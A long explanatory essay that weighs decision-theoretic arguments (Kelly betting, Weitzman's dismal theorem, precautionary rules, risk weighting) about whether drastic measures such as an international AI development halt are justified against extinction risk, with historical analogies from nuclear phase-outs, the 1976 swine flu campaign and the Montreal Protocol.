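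Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts for ever. Any chance of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this reasoning would forbid almost everything. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks that even crossing a street has more than a 10^−30 chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War.

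Taleb and colleagues answer such examples by arguing that life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so people can treat the danger from everyday actions as practically zero. This is sensible, but any probability above zero, however small, still gives infinity when multiplied by an infinite harm. To exempt everyday actions from their rule, they have to round small probabilities down to zero, which the infinite harm was supposed to make impossible.

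They would let the owner keep the dog in any case. Their rule covers only harm that can spread through a whole system, and a dog that kills its owner doesn't cause other dogs to kill theirs. AI is more likely to fall under the rule, because a company runs copies of the same model in many places at once. Every copy has the same flaws, just as every potato in a country that grows only one variety can be vulnerable to the same disease.

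### Why a gambler should not stake everything

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a series of favourable bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings, because every round multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by 1.2. But after ten rounds, the gambler has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting money and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

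Kelly's rule for an even-money bet is to stake a fraction of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which is 20% here. Wealth then grows by about 2% a round in the long run. A gambler who stakes 40% each round slowly gets poorer, even though every bet is favourable.

Applied to AI, the lesson seems to be that a technology that could kill everyone stakes everything humanity has, and that nobody should take such a bet, however good the odds. People disagree about whether this goes beyond ordinary decision theory. A Kelly gambler gives up the highest average winnings in money, but Kelly's rule is mathematically the same as maximizing expected utility when utility is logarithmic. On this view, the rule rests on an assumption about how much money is worth to people, not on a special principle about ruin.

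Defenders of the rule reply that it needs no such assumption, because over enough rounds a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. That is true, but staking everything still gives higher winnings on average, so someone who valued the thousandth million as much as the first should do that instead.

Using a logarithm doesn't settle the question for AI either. Jones also used a logarithmic curve and found that a one-in-three risk of extinction could be acceptable. He counted death as a finite loss, the person's remaining years. In Kelly's rule, having nothing is infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The argument against betting everything therefore depends on extinction being infinitely bad, and the same reasoning rules out crossing the street, which carries a small risk of death.

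Kelly's advice to divide up a bet is still useful if AI fails in small ways first. Developers can build a slightly stronger system, study it, and then decide whether to continue.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

Statisticians say that wealth has fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are rare but still common enough, and large enough, to dominate the total. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Weight has thin tails, so no one can weigh as much as ten average adults.

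The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought economists had made this mistake about climate change by leaving out its least likely and worst outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proves a result he named the dismal theorem. The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that people have to estimate how widely future outcomes could vary, using a limited number of observations. The second is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they get, without any upper limit.

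The first assumption makes the tails fat. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, the curve may be much wider than the data suggest, and allowing for that possibility makes extreme outcomes more likely. The second assumption makes those outcomes matter enormously. As disasters get worse, the value of a little extra consumption rises faster than their probability falls, so people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

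Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and he derives this minimum from the value of what would be lost. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If civilization is worth 1,000 times current consumption per person, his formula implies that people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times, roughly the figure economists use for an individual life, they should give up 33%.

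Either sacrifice is huge for such a small probability, which counts against the pet argument. But fat tails explain little of the lower figure. Jones's $10 million for a life is also a little over 100 times a year's income, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends large sacrifices to remove a 0.5% risk of death. In both cases the sacrifice has to remove the whole risk.

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes that might be comparable to climate change. He considered climate change the most worrying, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. His concern depended on how much people already know about a danger. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so they can be confident that a large impact is very unlikely. No such record exists for large, rapid warming. AI also has a short record, so in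 this respect it is more like the climate than like asteroids.

People who worry about fat tails can disagree about which technologies have them. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the genes can spread and engineers have skipped the slow, local testing that happens through natural selection. Weitzman thinks a disaster from these crops is extremely unlikely, because countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature and wild plants carry the ones that survived. So adopting a stricter rule for fat-tailed dangers would not settle whether the rule applies to AI.

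The best-known reply to the dismal theorem is *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, in which the climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects that nobody should put an unlimited value on avoiding a disaster. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With the preferences Weitzman assumes, society would pay even if the probability of an impact were 10^−1,000,000.

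Nordhaus also argues that the theorem holds only if the tails are extremely fat. He looked at falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if people's risk aversion is at least 1 plus a number that measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. He takes that number to be about 3, so risk aversion would have to be at least 4. He considers that implausibly high, and Weitzman uses a value of 2.

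This is useful evidence about wars and economic collapses, but every country in the data had a surviving world to trade with and get help from, so falls in national output can't show how likely it is that nobody survives. On climate change, the evidence is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* applies a statistical test to three widely used economic models and finds that two don't support the theorem, while the third does when it gives enough weight to the distant future. Previously published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions give the theorem qualified support.

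Another of Nordhaus's objections, which applies directly to AI, is that the dismal theorem includes an expected loss but no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which policy is best, however terrible they are. The break-even rule already allows for this, since it counts only the risk a remedy removes.

Nordhaus is also hopeful that society will learn more about the climate in time to avoid the worst, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*. That hope is reasonable for a danger that develops over centuries. With AI, it depends on whether people get a clear warning while they can still respond. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" among the unlikely events that deserve careful attention.

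Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. One idea that survives Nordhaus's criticism is that people shouldn't leave a catastrophe out of the calculation just because its probability is hard to measure. But including it doesn't mean that every remedy does more good than harm, and Weitzman worried that applying his result too literally would "freeze all progress".

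### Choosing the least bad worst case

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is. Under the mildest of these rules, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment takes this approach but covers only "cost-effective measures". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, considers such versions sensible and grants in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that regulation can be justified without decisive evidence of harm. Defenders of the pet argument can agree, since they deny only that a halt would be cost-effective.

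A much stricter rule is to compare the worst thing that could happen under each option and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Decision theorists call this maximin. If people always followed it, they would give away every dog. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore proposed in 2006 that people should follow it only under certain conditions:

- They have no reliable information about the probabilities.
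- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.

The threat also has to be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle, reports that scholars agree it doesn't apply to far-fetched fantasies, though they disagree about almost everything else in it.

Keeping a dog fails Gardiner's test, because people know roughly how often dogs kill. AI meets some of the conditions fairly well. Its probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and enough researchers take the danger seriously that it is hard to call it a fantasy, although Pinker would call it one. It is harder to show that people care little about the gains they would give up. A healthy person who is happy with life as it is might care little about what advanced AI could add, but someone with an incurable disease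 cares a great deal and won't regard the world without AI as an acceptable minimum.

People therefore have to decide whether the remedy does great harm, as the pet argument assumes, before they know whether Gardiner's rule applies. *There is no core to precaution* raises a broader objection. It uses examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many different practices, and that no single decision rule captures them all.

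In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein recommends special precautions against worst-case outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay too long when they have to pay for precautions now and the benefits come much later. Third, a risk with a known probability differs from one whose probability nobody knows. Only the third reason could justify departing from expected value, because the first two are reasons to calculate it properly and act on the result.

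His more practical advice about irreversible harm, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is to treat precautions like a financial option. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now for the ability to prevent it later. For AI, this could mean developing ways to check what large data centres are doing, so that governments could stop a training run if the evidence of danger grew stronger. This would require far less sacrifice than a halt today, but the option is useless if the evidence arrives too late to act on.

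### The taxi at the opening bridge

Häggström compares Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that is opening for a ship. You are in the taxi with the two people closest to you. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse.

Häggström acknowledges three differences between the cases. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe caused by a new AI model. The stakes are much higher with AI, because it could do far more good than saving five minutes and could kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked hardly anyone, if anyone. He thinks all three require even more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

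The difference in stakes doesn't clearly help his case, because the possible gain grows along with the possible loss. Expected value is also enough to reject the taxi ride, without a stricter rule. A passenger with 40 years to live who accepted a 1% chance of death to save five minutes would lose almost five months on average, more than 40,000 times the time saved.

Suppose instead that one of your relatives is having a heart attack, and jumping the bridge would raise their chance of surviving from 50% to 60% if the taxi gets across. On average, 3.5 of the four people in the car survive if the taxi waits and 3.56 if it jumps. Refusing is no longer obviously right, even though the risk to everyone else is still 1%.

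The dog is an easier case than either, because the risk is much smaller than that of the jump and the benefit lasts for years. Defenders of AI compare their case to the heart attack, because people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. That may be true of AI as a whole, but the benefit of any one release is what people gain by having the model now instead of after further testing, which may be closer to saving five minutes.

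The driver's question is the more important part of the example. If the passengers understand the danger and agree to the jump, the driver isn't imposing the risk on them. AI companies have no such agreement from the public. There is at least one precedent for taking such a risk without public agreement. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the question "highly desirable". The Manhattan Project went ahead with the test in secret.

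Requiring everyone's consent would be far too strict, as Häggström recognizes. A single objector could stop any project that affects the whole population. But without individual vetoes, some people will face risks they never accepted. He therefore looks to collective consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well.

Collective consent would settle who decides but not how much risk to accept, since an informed majority might vote either to continue or to stop. Voters could still make the pet argument during the campaign, but it wouldn't justify a company in going ahead without a vote.

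Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He says this deserves serious weight, but he doesn't propose zero risk and isn't prepared to call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. He objects to the companies mainly because he thinks the present danger is well above 10%. He wants developers to show that the danger is small before they release a model.

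### When the remedy is dangerous too

Every strict rule so far faces the general objection that remedies can be catastrophic too. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, calls the precautionary principle incoherent because there are risks on all sides, including risks created by precautions. A rule against any action that might lead to disaster may therefore forbid the precaution as well. Doing nothing is also a choice that may lead to disaster.

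The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection precise in 2002. He considered a "catastrophe principle", under which any possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe, however small, is enough reason to prevent the activity. But someone can always describe a way for the prevention to cause a catastrophe too. Cutting fossil fuel use might wreck the economy, and the resulting hardship might lead to nuclear war. The principle then requires people both to cut fossil fuel use and not to cut it.

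A rule that excludes every option with any chance of extinction would exclude both banning advanced AI and allowing it, because advanced AI might kill everyone and enforcing a ban might start a nuclear war. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help people choose either, because a 10% chance of an infinite loss and a 0.1% chance of one have the same infinite expected loss.

One response is to count only realistic dangers, as Gardiner does. This rules out the most contrived objections to a precaution, which rely on elaborate stories about how it might end the world. But it doesn't rule out the objection that enforcing a worldwide ban could start a war, which is realistic given that Yudkowsky's own proposal includes airstrikes on data centres.

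Another response is to stop the activity that causes a threat rather than add a new protection against it. Taleb and colleagues consider this usually wiser, because added interventions often have consequences nobody foresaw. This reasoning favors halting training over, say, building a powerful AI to guard against other AIs. But a lasting worldwide halt would need inspectors, surveillance and the threat of force, which are themselves added interventions.

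A stricter rule also depends on people having a safer alternative. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty the philosophical problem of our time* recommends the precautionary principle when nobody can calculate the risk of ruin and viable alternatives exist. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point in reply to critics who warn of famine without genetically modified crops. They compare the critics' argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and say that better economic and agricultural policies would relieve hunger without the risk. If safer, more specialized AI could provide most of the hoped-for medicines, the same reply would work against people who say that a halt would lead to too many deaths.

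The objection defeats rules that forbid any chance of catastrophe, but not rules that compare the chances under different options. People could choose the option with the lowest total probability of extinction, counting the dangers of the remedy along with those of AI. This rule gives an answer whenever the probabilities differ. On Alexander's figures, a 30-year pause that removed the whole risk from AI would lower the total probability of extinction by about six percentage points, so the rule would require it. But the rule would also require the pause for a reduction of one in a billion, whatever people had to give up. It avoids paralysis by ignoring these sacrifices, so it repeats the problem of fanaticism.

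### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A less extreme rule gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, while still counting the other outcomes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of choosing between law school and music school. Law school offers a 99% chance of a good career, worth 1 unit, and music school offers a 10% chance of a wonderful one, worth 10. Failure is worth nothing. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music is slightly better on average, but Buchak thinks a cautious person can reasonably choose law.

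In her theory, such a person gives the better outcome a weight smaller than its probability and gives the rest of the weight to the worse outcome. If they square the probability, the 10% chance of success in music counts as only 1%, and music school is worth 0.1. The 99% chance of success in law counts as 98%, so law school is still worth 0.98.

Squaring the probability of survival roughly doubles small risks of extinction. A 99% chance of survival counts as 98%, so a 1% risk counts as almost 2%. A one-year delay that leads to 62 million deaths would then break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8. The superforecasters' estimate of the whole risk, 0.38%, is still just too low to justify the delay. Someone more cautious might cube the probabilities, and would accept the delay if it removed about 70% of that risk.

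So caution can change the decision, but the downsides of a precaution still matter. Buchak chose squaring to keep her example simple, and she thinks people can reasonably hold a wide range of attitudes to risk. These attitudes matter most when outcomes differ greatly and people get only one chance. A coin flip for a few dollars is less risky if you can repeat it many times, because the wins and losses even out, but humanity can't make up for extinction with later wins.

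Giving bad outcomes extra weight also doesn't require the probabilities to be unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from aversion to bad outcomes, and argues that aversion to bad outcomes is the better basis for precaution. If that is right, people could agree on the exact risk from AI and still have good reason to demand a larger margin of safety than expected value requires.

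A government has to choose for millions of people whose attitudes to risk it doesn't know. Buchak argues that it should take a risk on their behalf only if even the most cautious reasonable person would take it. For climate policy, she concludes that people should accept very costly limits on human activity even if the risk of disaster is fairly small.

Her conclusion is harder to apply to AI, because people may also die as a result of a delay. A cautious, healthy 30-year-old has good reason to wait for a safer system, but an equally cautious patient with a year to live may want the system now, since that patient will almost certainly die without it.

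## What drastic remedies cost, and how certain the cost is

An owner who gives up a dog knows what the loss will be. The pet argument assumes that a halt to AI would likewise do definite harm to prevent an unlikely disaster. Opponents of a halt usually mention lost growth and delayed cures first. Some of the other harms they cite would follow from any halt by definition, while others, such as war and dictatorship, are guesses no firmer than those about extinction.

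### What a halt would involve

The most detailed plan comes from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its R1 model. Training runs above a hundredth of that limit would need official approval. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The agreement would also prohibit some research, and officials would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. People could still use existing models.

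Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier on that count. The inspections, the bans and the losses to the industry are practically certain, because any real halt would involve them.

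The loss of freedom is harder to estimate. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends a milder scheme called Plan A, which would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. He compares it to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which frustrate doctors and patients but haven't produced a police state. He expects AI chips to become a few percent more expensive, while the price of computing falls 30% a year. But he counts Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models as a real loss of freedom.

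The comparison with medicines works better for factories than for research. Drug laws let chemists study how stimulants work, but a lasting halt has to stop people from finding ways to train powerful models with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check on such research but leaves open which research they should ban. Until someone decides that, nobody can say whether the rules would affect a few hundred specialists or much of computer science.

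Surveillance may also have to grow as a halt goes on. The economist Li Gan models a pause between two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. But both countries keep adding computing power, so the follower needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so they have to look harder. In Gan's main example, the necessary inspections become too expensive for a voluntary agreement after about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin.

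These figures illustrate a model and don't predict what real governments would do, but they show how the amount of surveillance needed depends on its purpose. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. By Gan's formula, lowering that chance to 10% takes six times as much inspection, which is over three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Someone who thinks a single successful cheat could kill everyone therefore has to accept much heavier surveillance than someone who only wants to discourage cheating.

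### Harms that may never happen

Some opponents think only a worldwide police state could keep a long halt in place. They may be right, but this is a prediction about politics decades from now, and nobody has a record of getting such predictions right. The risk of war is similarly uncertain. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions failed, and a nuclear power might respond with force. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* points out that the risks of controls grow with their severity. A critic who uses this argument has to estimate the chance of war and compare it with the chance of an AI catastrophe, since neither is certain.

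Another worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that AI is already harming people and is sure to worsen inequality, and that industry leaders who warn of rogue AI have proposed rules that would entrench their own power. They don't measure how much attention the warnings divert. If the warnings do divert attention, they would do so even if no government ever ordered a halt. A halt might help with some present concerns, since it would also slow job losses. Lazar and colleagues favour institutions that reduce today's harms and prepare for later ones.

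People also disagree about what would happen when a halt ended. Progress might be dangerously fast, because developers would have stockpiled chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone trains new AI systems. Without a pause, AI in Gan's model takes 18 months to advance from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing the best human experts in every field. After a two-year pause, developers have 16 times as much computing power, and the same advance takes about six and a half months. AI that surpasses the best experts would still arrive about a year later, but people would have far less time to react to each step.

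wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, predicts the reverse. On this view investors are driving the current pace, and a pause would frighten them off and make the process hard to restart. The AI researcher Katja Grace finds it hard to believe that people would forget about a technology this valuable. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares the worry to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put it out, in case they can never get warm again. A halt can't lead both to a sudden rush and to permanent stagnation, so a critic who cites both is describing two possibilities, and neither is certain. Governments could also prevent the rush by limiting chip production during the halt.

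| Claimed harm | How certain it is | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, bans and lost business | Near certain | Chip makers, AI companies, their investors and researchers |
| No new open-weight models | Near certain if the halt includes a ban | People and countries that rely on free models |
| A smaller lead over rivals | Near certain if one country or company stops alone | Whoever stops |
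| Permanent tyranny or war over enforcement | As uncertain as the AI catastrophe | Potentially everyone |
| Less attention to present harms | Plausible but unmeasured | People whom AI already harms |
| A rush when the halt ends, or no restart | Uncertain, and the two exclude each other | Everyone alive then, and people still waiting for AI's benefits |

The pet argument is correct that drastic remedies are certain to do some harm. But the certain harms are mostly lost money and inconvenience for a fairly small group, while the worst harms are only predicted.

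### Stopping alone

Much of the recent argument is about whether one company or country should stop even if the others don't. In November 2026, two writers with very different levels of concern both said it should not.

Decker, the less worried of the two, argues that safety is expensive. A company that is well ahead can monitor its models closely and delay a risky release, while a company with a close rival will skimp on safety. If the careful companies stop now, they lose the lead that would let them be careful later, when it matters more. He compares a pause today to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless. His post is sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, though he says his views are independent of it. The sponsorship is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong.

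His best point is the one about the lead. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that AI is safe, so a pause until we are certain would never end. But he says that people never know for certain that they understand each other, and have to be content with communication being "solved enough". By the same reasoning, a pause could end when AI is safe enough.

Alexander has a p(doom) of 20% but opposes stopping alone, a policy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which says that companies should stop, employees should resign and countries should ban AI progress, whatever their rivals do. Alexander's first choice is a pause that every government agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted in *Better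 Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen. In that case he wants the careful companies to be in front, so that they have time to make their most powerful system safe before the others catch up. They lose that chance if they have already stopped or their careful employees have left.

Small changes in probability could determine whether a company reduces the risk of extinction by stopping on its own. Suppose a global pause has a 40% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 10% with a pause and 20% without one. The total risk is then 16%. If the company's decision to stop raises the chance of a pause to 45%, the total risk falls to 15.5%. But if stopping also lets a more reckless company take the lead, and this raises the risk without a pause to 21%, the gain disappears. Nobody can measure effects this small, so neither side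 can claim that stopping alone is certain to help or to do harm.

Gan's model suggests that a leader can stop for longer than people assume. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Gan points out that a follower advances partly by copying the leader, and has less and less to copy as it closes in. Suppose the follower's own research closes the gap at a steady speed a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. If u = δG/a is the ratio of copying to research when the leader stops, then

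time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When copying provides 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the ratio of pause to lead is 2, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. When the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1. No one has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Gan inferred the share from the AI Futures Project's guess that a leader could pause for about a year.

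In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do, so pausing alone achieves nearly as much as an agreement. But this result assumes that the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless too. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% even if both countries pause for 24 months.

Other critics object to Alexander's reasoning on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback plan amounts to racing, because it calls for the people who consider themselves the good ones to build dangerous AI before anyone else does. He applies a rule from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company trusts itself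 more than its rivals, they all accelerate. The objection is serious because the companies can't all be the most careful one.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) questions whether the only choices are stopping for good and carrying on. He proposes that a leading company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project similarly recommends that countries pause as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks fail. The company or country would lose a few months of its lead, a limited and mostly predictable loss. But it would have to recognize when the pause had failed, and Irving warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

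### Whether safety work could make things worse

Drastic remedies are not the only ones that might backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that ordinary safety work could be harmful too. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Safety work may do the same for AI if it prevents the small failures and lets developers carry on until a large one. The argument has four premises:

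- AI will eventually fail badly, in an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be.
- Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time of its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three objections. Safety might improve faster than danger grows, people might limit the damage, or the later benefits and lessons might outweigh a worse first failure. They reply to all three that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety.

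The weak point is the focus on the first failure. Suppose there is a large catastrophe at the end of the climb, and safety work has a probability s of preventing it for good. Without safety work, a small failure comes first, and there is a probability k that it frightens people into preventing the catastrophe. If X is the loss from the catastrophe and D the loss from the small failure, the expected loss is (1 − s)X with safety work and D + (1 − k)X without it. Safety work is better when

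s > k − D/X

If the small failure kills 10,000 people and the catastrophe kills eight billion, D/X is close to zero. The question is then whether safety work is more likely than a small disaster to prevent the catastrophe. A small disaster might well be more likely to prevent it, but it isn't safe to assume that people would stop building stronger models afterward. AI companies kept building them after the hacking incidents of 2026, though those killed nobody.

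Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety work is harmful on one climb, it is harmful on every climb. That doesn't follow when the climbs are connected. In their own example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes his first attack bigger, but you should still save it, because the town and the city are in danger either way. They grant this, but add that real cases are less clear, since the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They also accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them.

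Even if the argument works, it doesn't support keeping the pet. Its first premise is that disaster is certain, while the pet argument's is that disaster is improbable. And if helping the climber is dangerous because it keeps her climbing, the obvious response is to get her down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences.

### What it cost to close nuclear reactors

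Germany's nuclear phase-out is a drastic remedy whose cost economists have estimated. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the loss at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated $12 billion and about 1,100 deaths a year.

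These death figures are estimates from models of how pollution spreads and how much it shortens lives, not counts of individual deaths. The gap between the two versions shows how much the total depends on the method. Defenders of the phase-out can also argue that it strengthened political support for wind and solar power, an effect the comparison leaves out.

By the break-even rule, the closures still seem to have been a mistake. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly €175 billion. To justify a loss of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures had to prevent a 2% to 5% annual chance of an accident on that scale. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for nearly 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents that serious, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.13% chance of such an accident each year.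 The pet argument was right about German reactors, and people could check it against thousands of reactor-years of evidence.

Japan shut all its reactors, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied on them most. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used and how many more died in cold weather as a result. They found about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28% of the population. That is slightly more than the deaths they cite from the evacuation around Fukushima, and far more than the roughly 130 radiation deaths in one projection. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, instead attribute most of the drop in electricity use to government appeals to save power, and find that more people died on very hot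 days because they used less air conditioning. If they are right, milder appeals might have prevented many of the deaths even with the reactors shut.

The remedy harmed both countries, but few people noticed because the deaths were scattered. How much harm it did depended on what replaced nuclear power. If Germany had closed coal plants instead, or had enough spare clean electricity, the air would have been healthier.

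### The epidemic that never came

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one from 1918, and tests showed it had infected about 230 others. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The campaign began in October and gave more than 40 million vaccinations. It ended in December, when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 400 in all.

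This precaution was costly, but it wasn't a drastic remedy in the pet argument's sense, because nobody had to give up a source of benefits. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they report that the experts' private guesses at the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%, but that Ford never heard a number. They fault officials for being overconfident on thin evidence and for deciding too much at once. One adviser suggested ordering the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else, but officials committed to production and vaccination together and set no conditions for reconsidering.

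Ford's vaccination campaign looks better in expected value than its reputation suggests. By the estimates of the time, the 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of another one meant 1,400 expected deaths. The vaccine caused some 20 deaths, since about one in 20 Guillain-Barré patients died. David Sencer, who ran the federal Centers for Disease Control in 1976, defended the campaign 30 years later by arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. But Neustadt and Fineberg have the better argument, because a stockpile would have provided most of the protection and harmed nobody while it was in storage.

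### Costly action that people are glad they took

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They signed it two weeks before scientists announced the results of the expedition that firmly tied these chemicals to the ozone hole over Antarctica. The American government estimated at the time that, over nearly two centuries, the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

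The remedy also cost less than expected. *Falling Prices* (Hodges 1997) reports that in 1988 officials expected to pay $3.55 a kilogram to halve production within ten years. By 1993 they were planning to end production altogether by 1996, at $2.45 a kilogram, because manufacturers had found substitutes once they knew a deadline was coming. An AI halt would be harder, since no known substitute would do everything people hope for from advanced AI. So although the treaty is good evidence that opponents can exaggerate a remedy's harm, it is weak evidence that they are exaggerating the harm of an AI halt.

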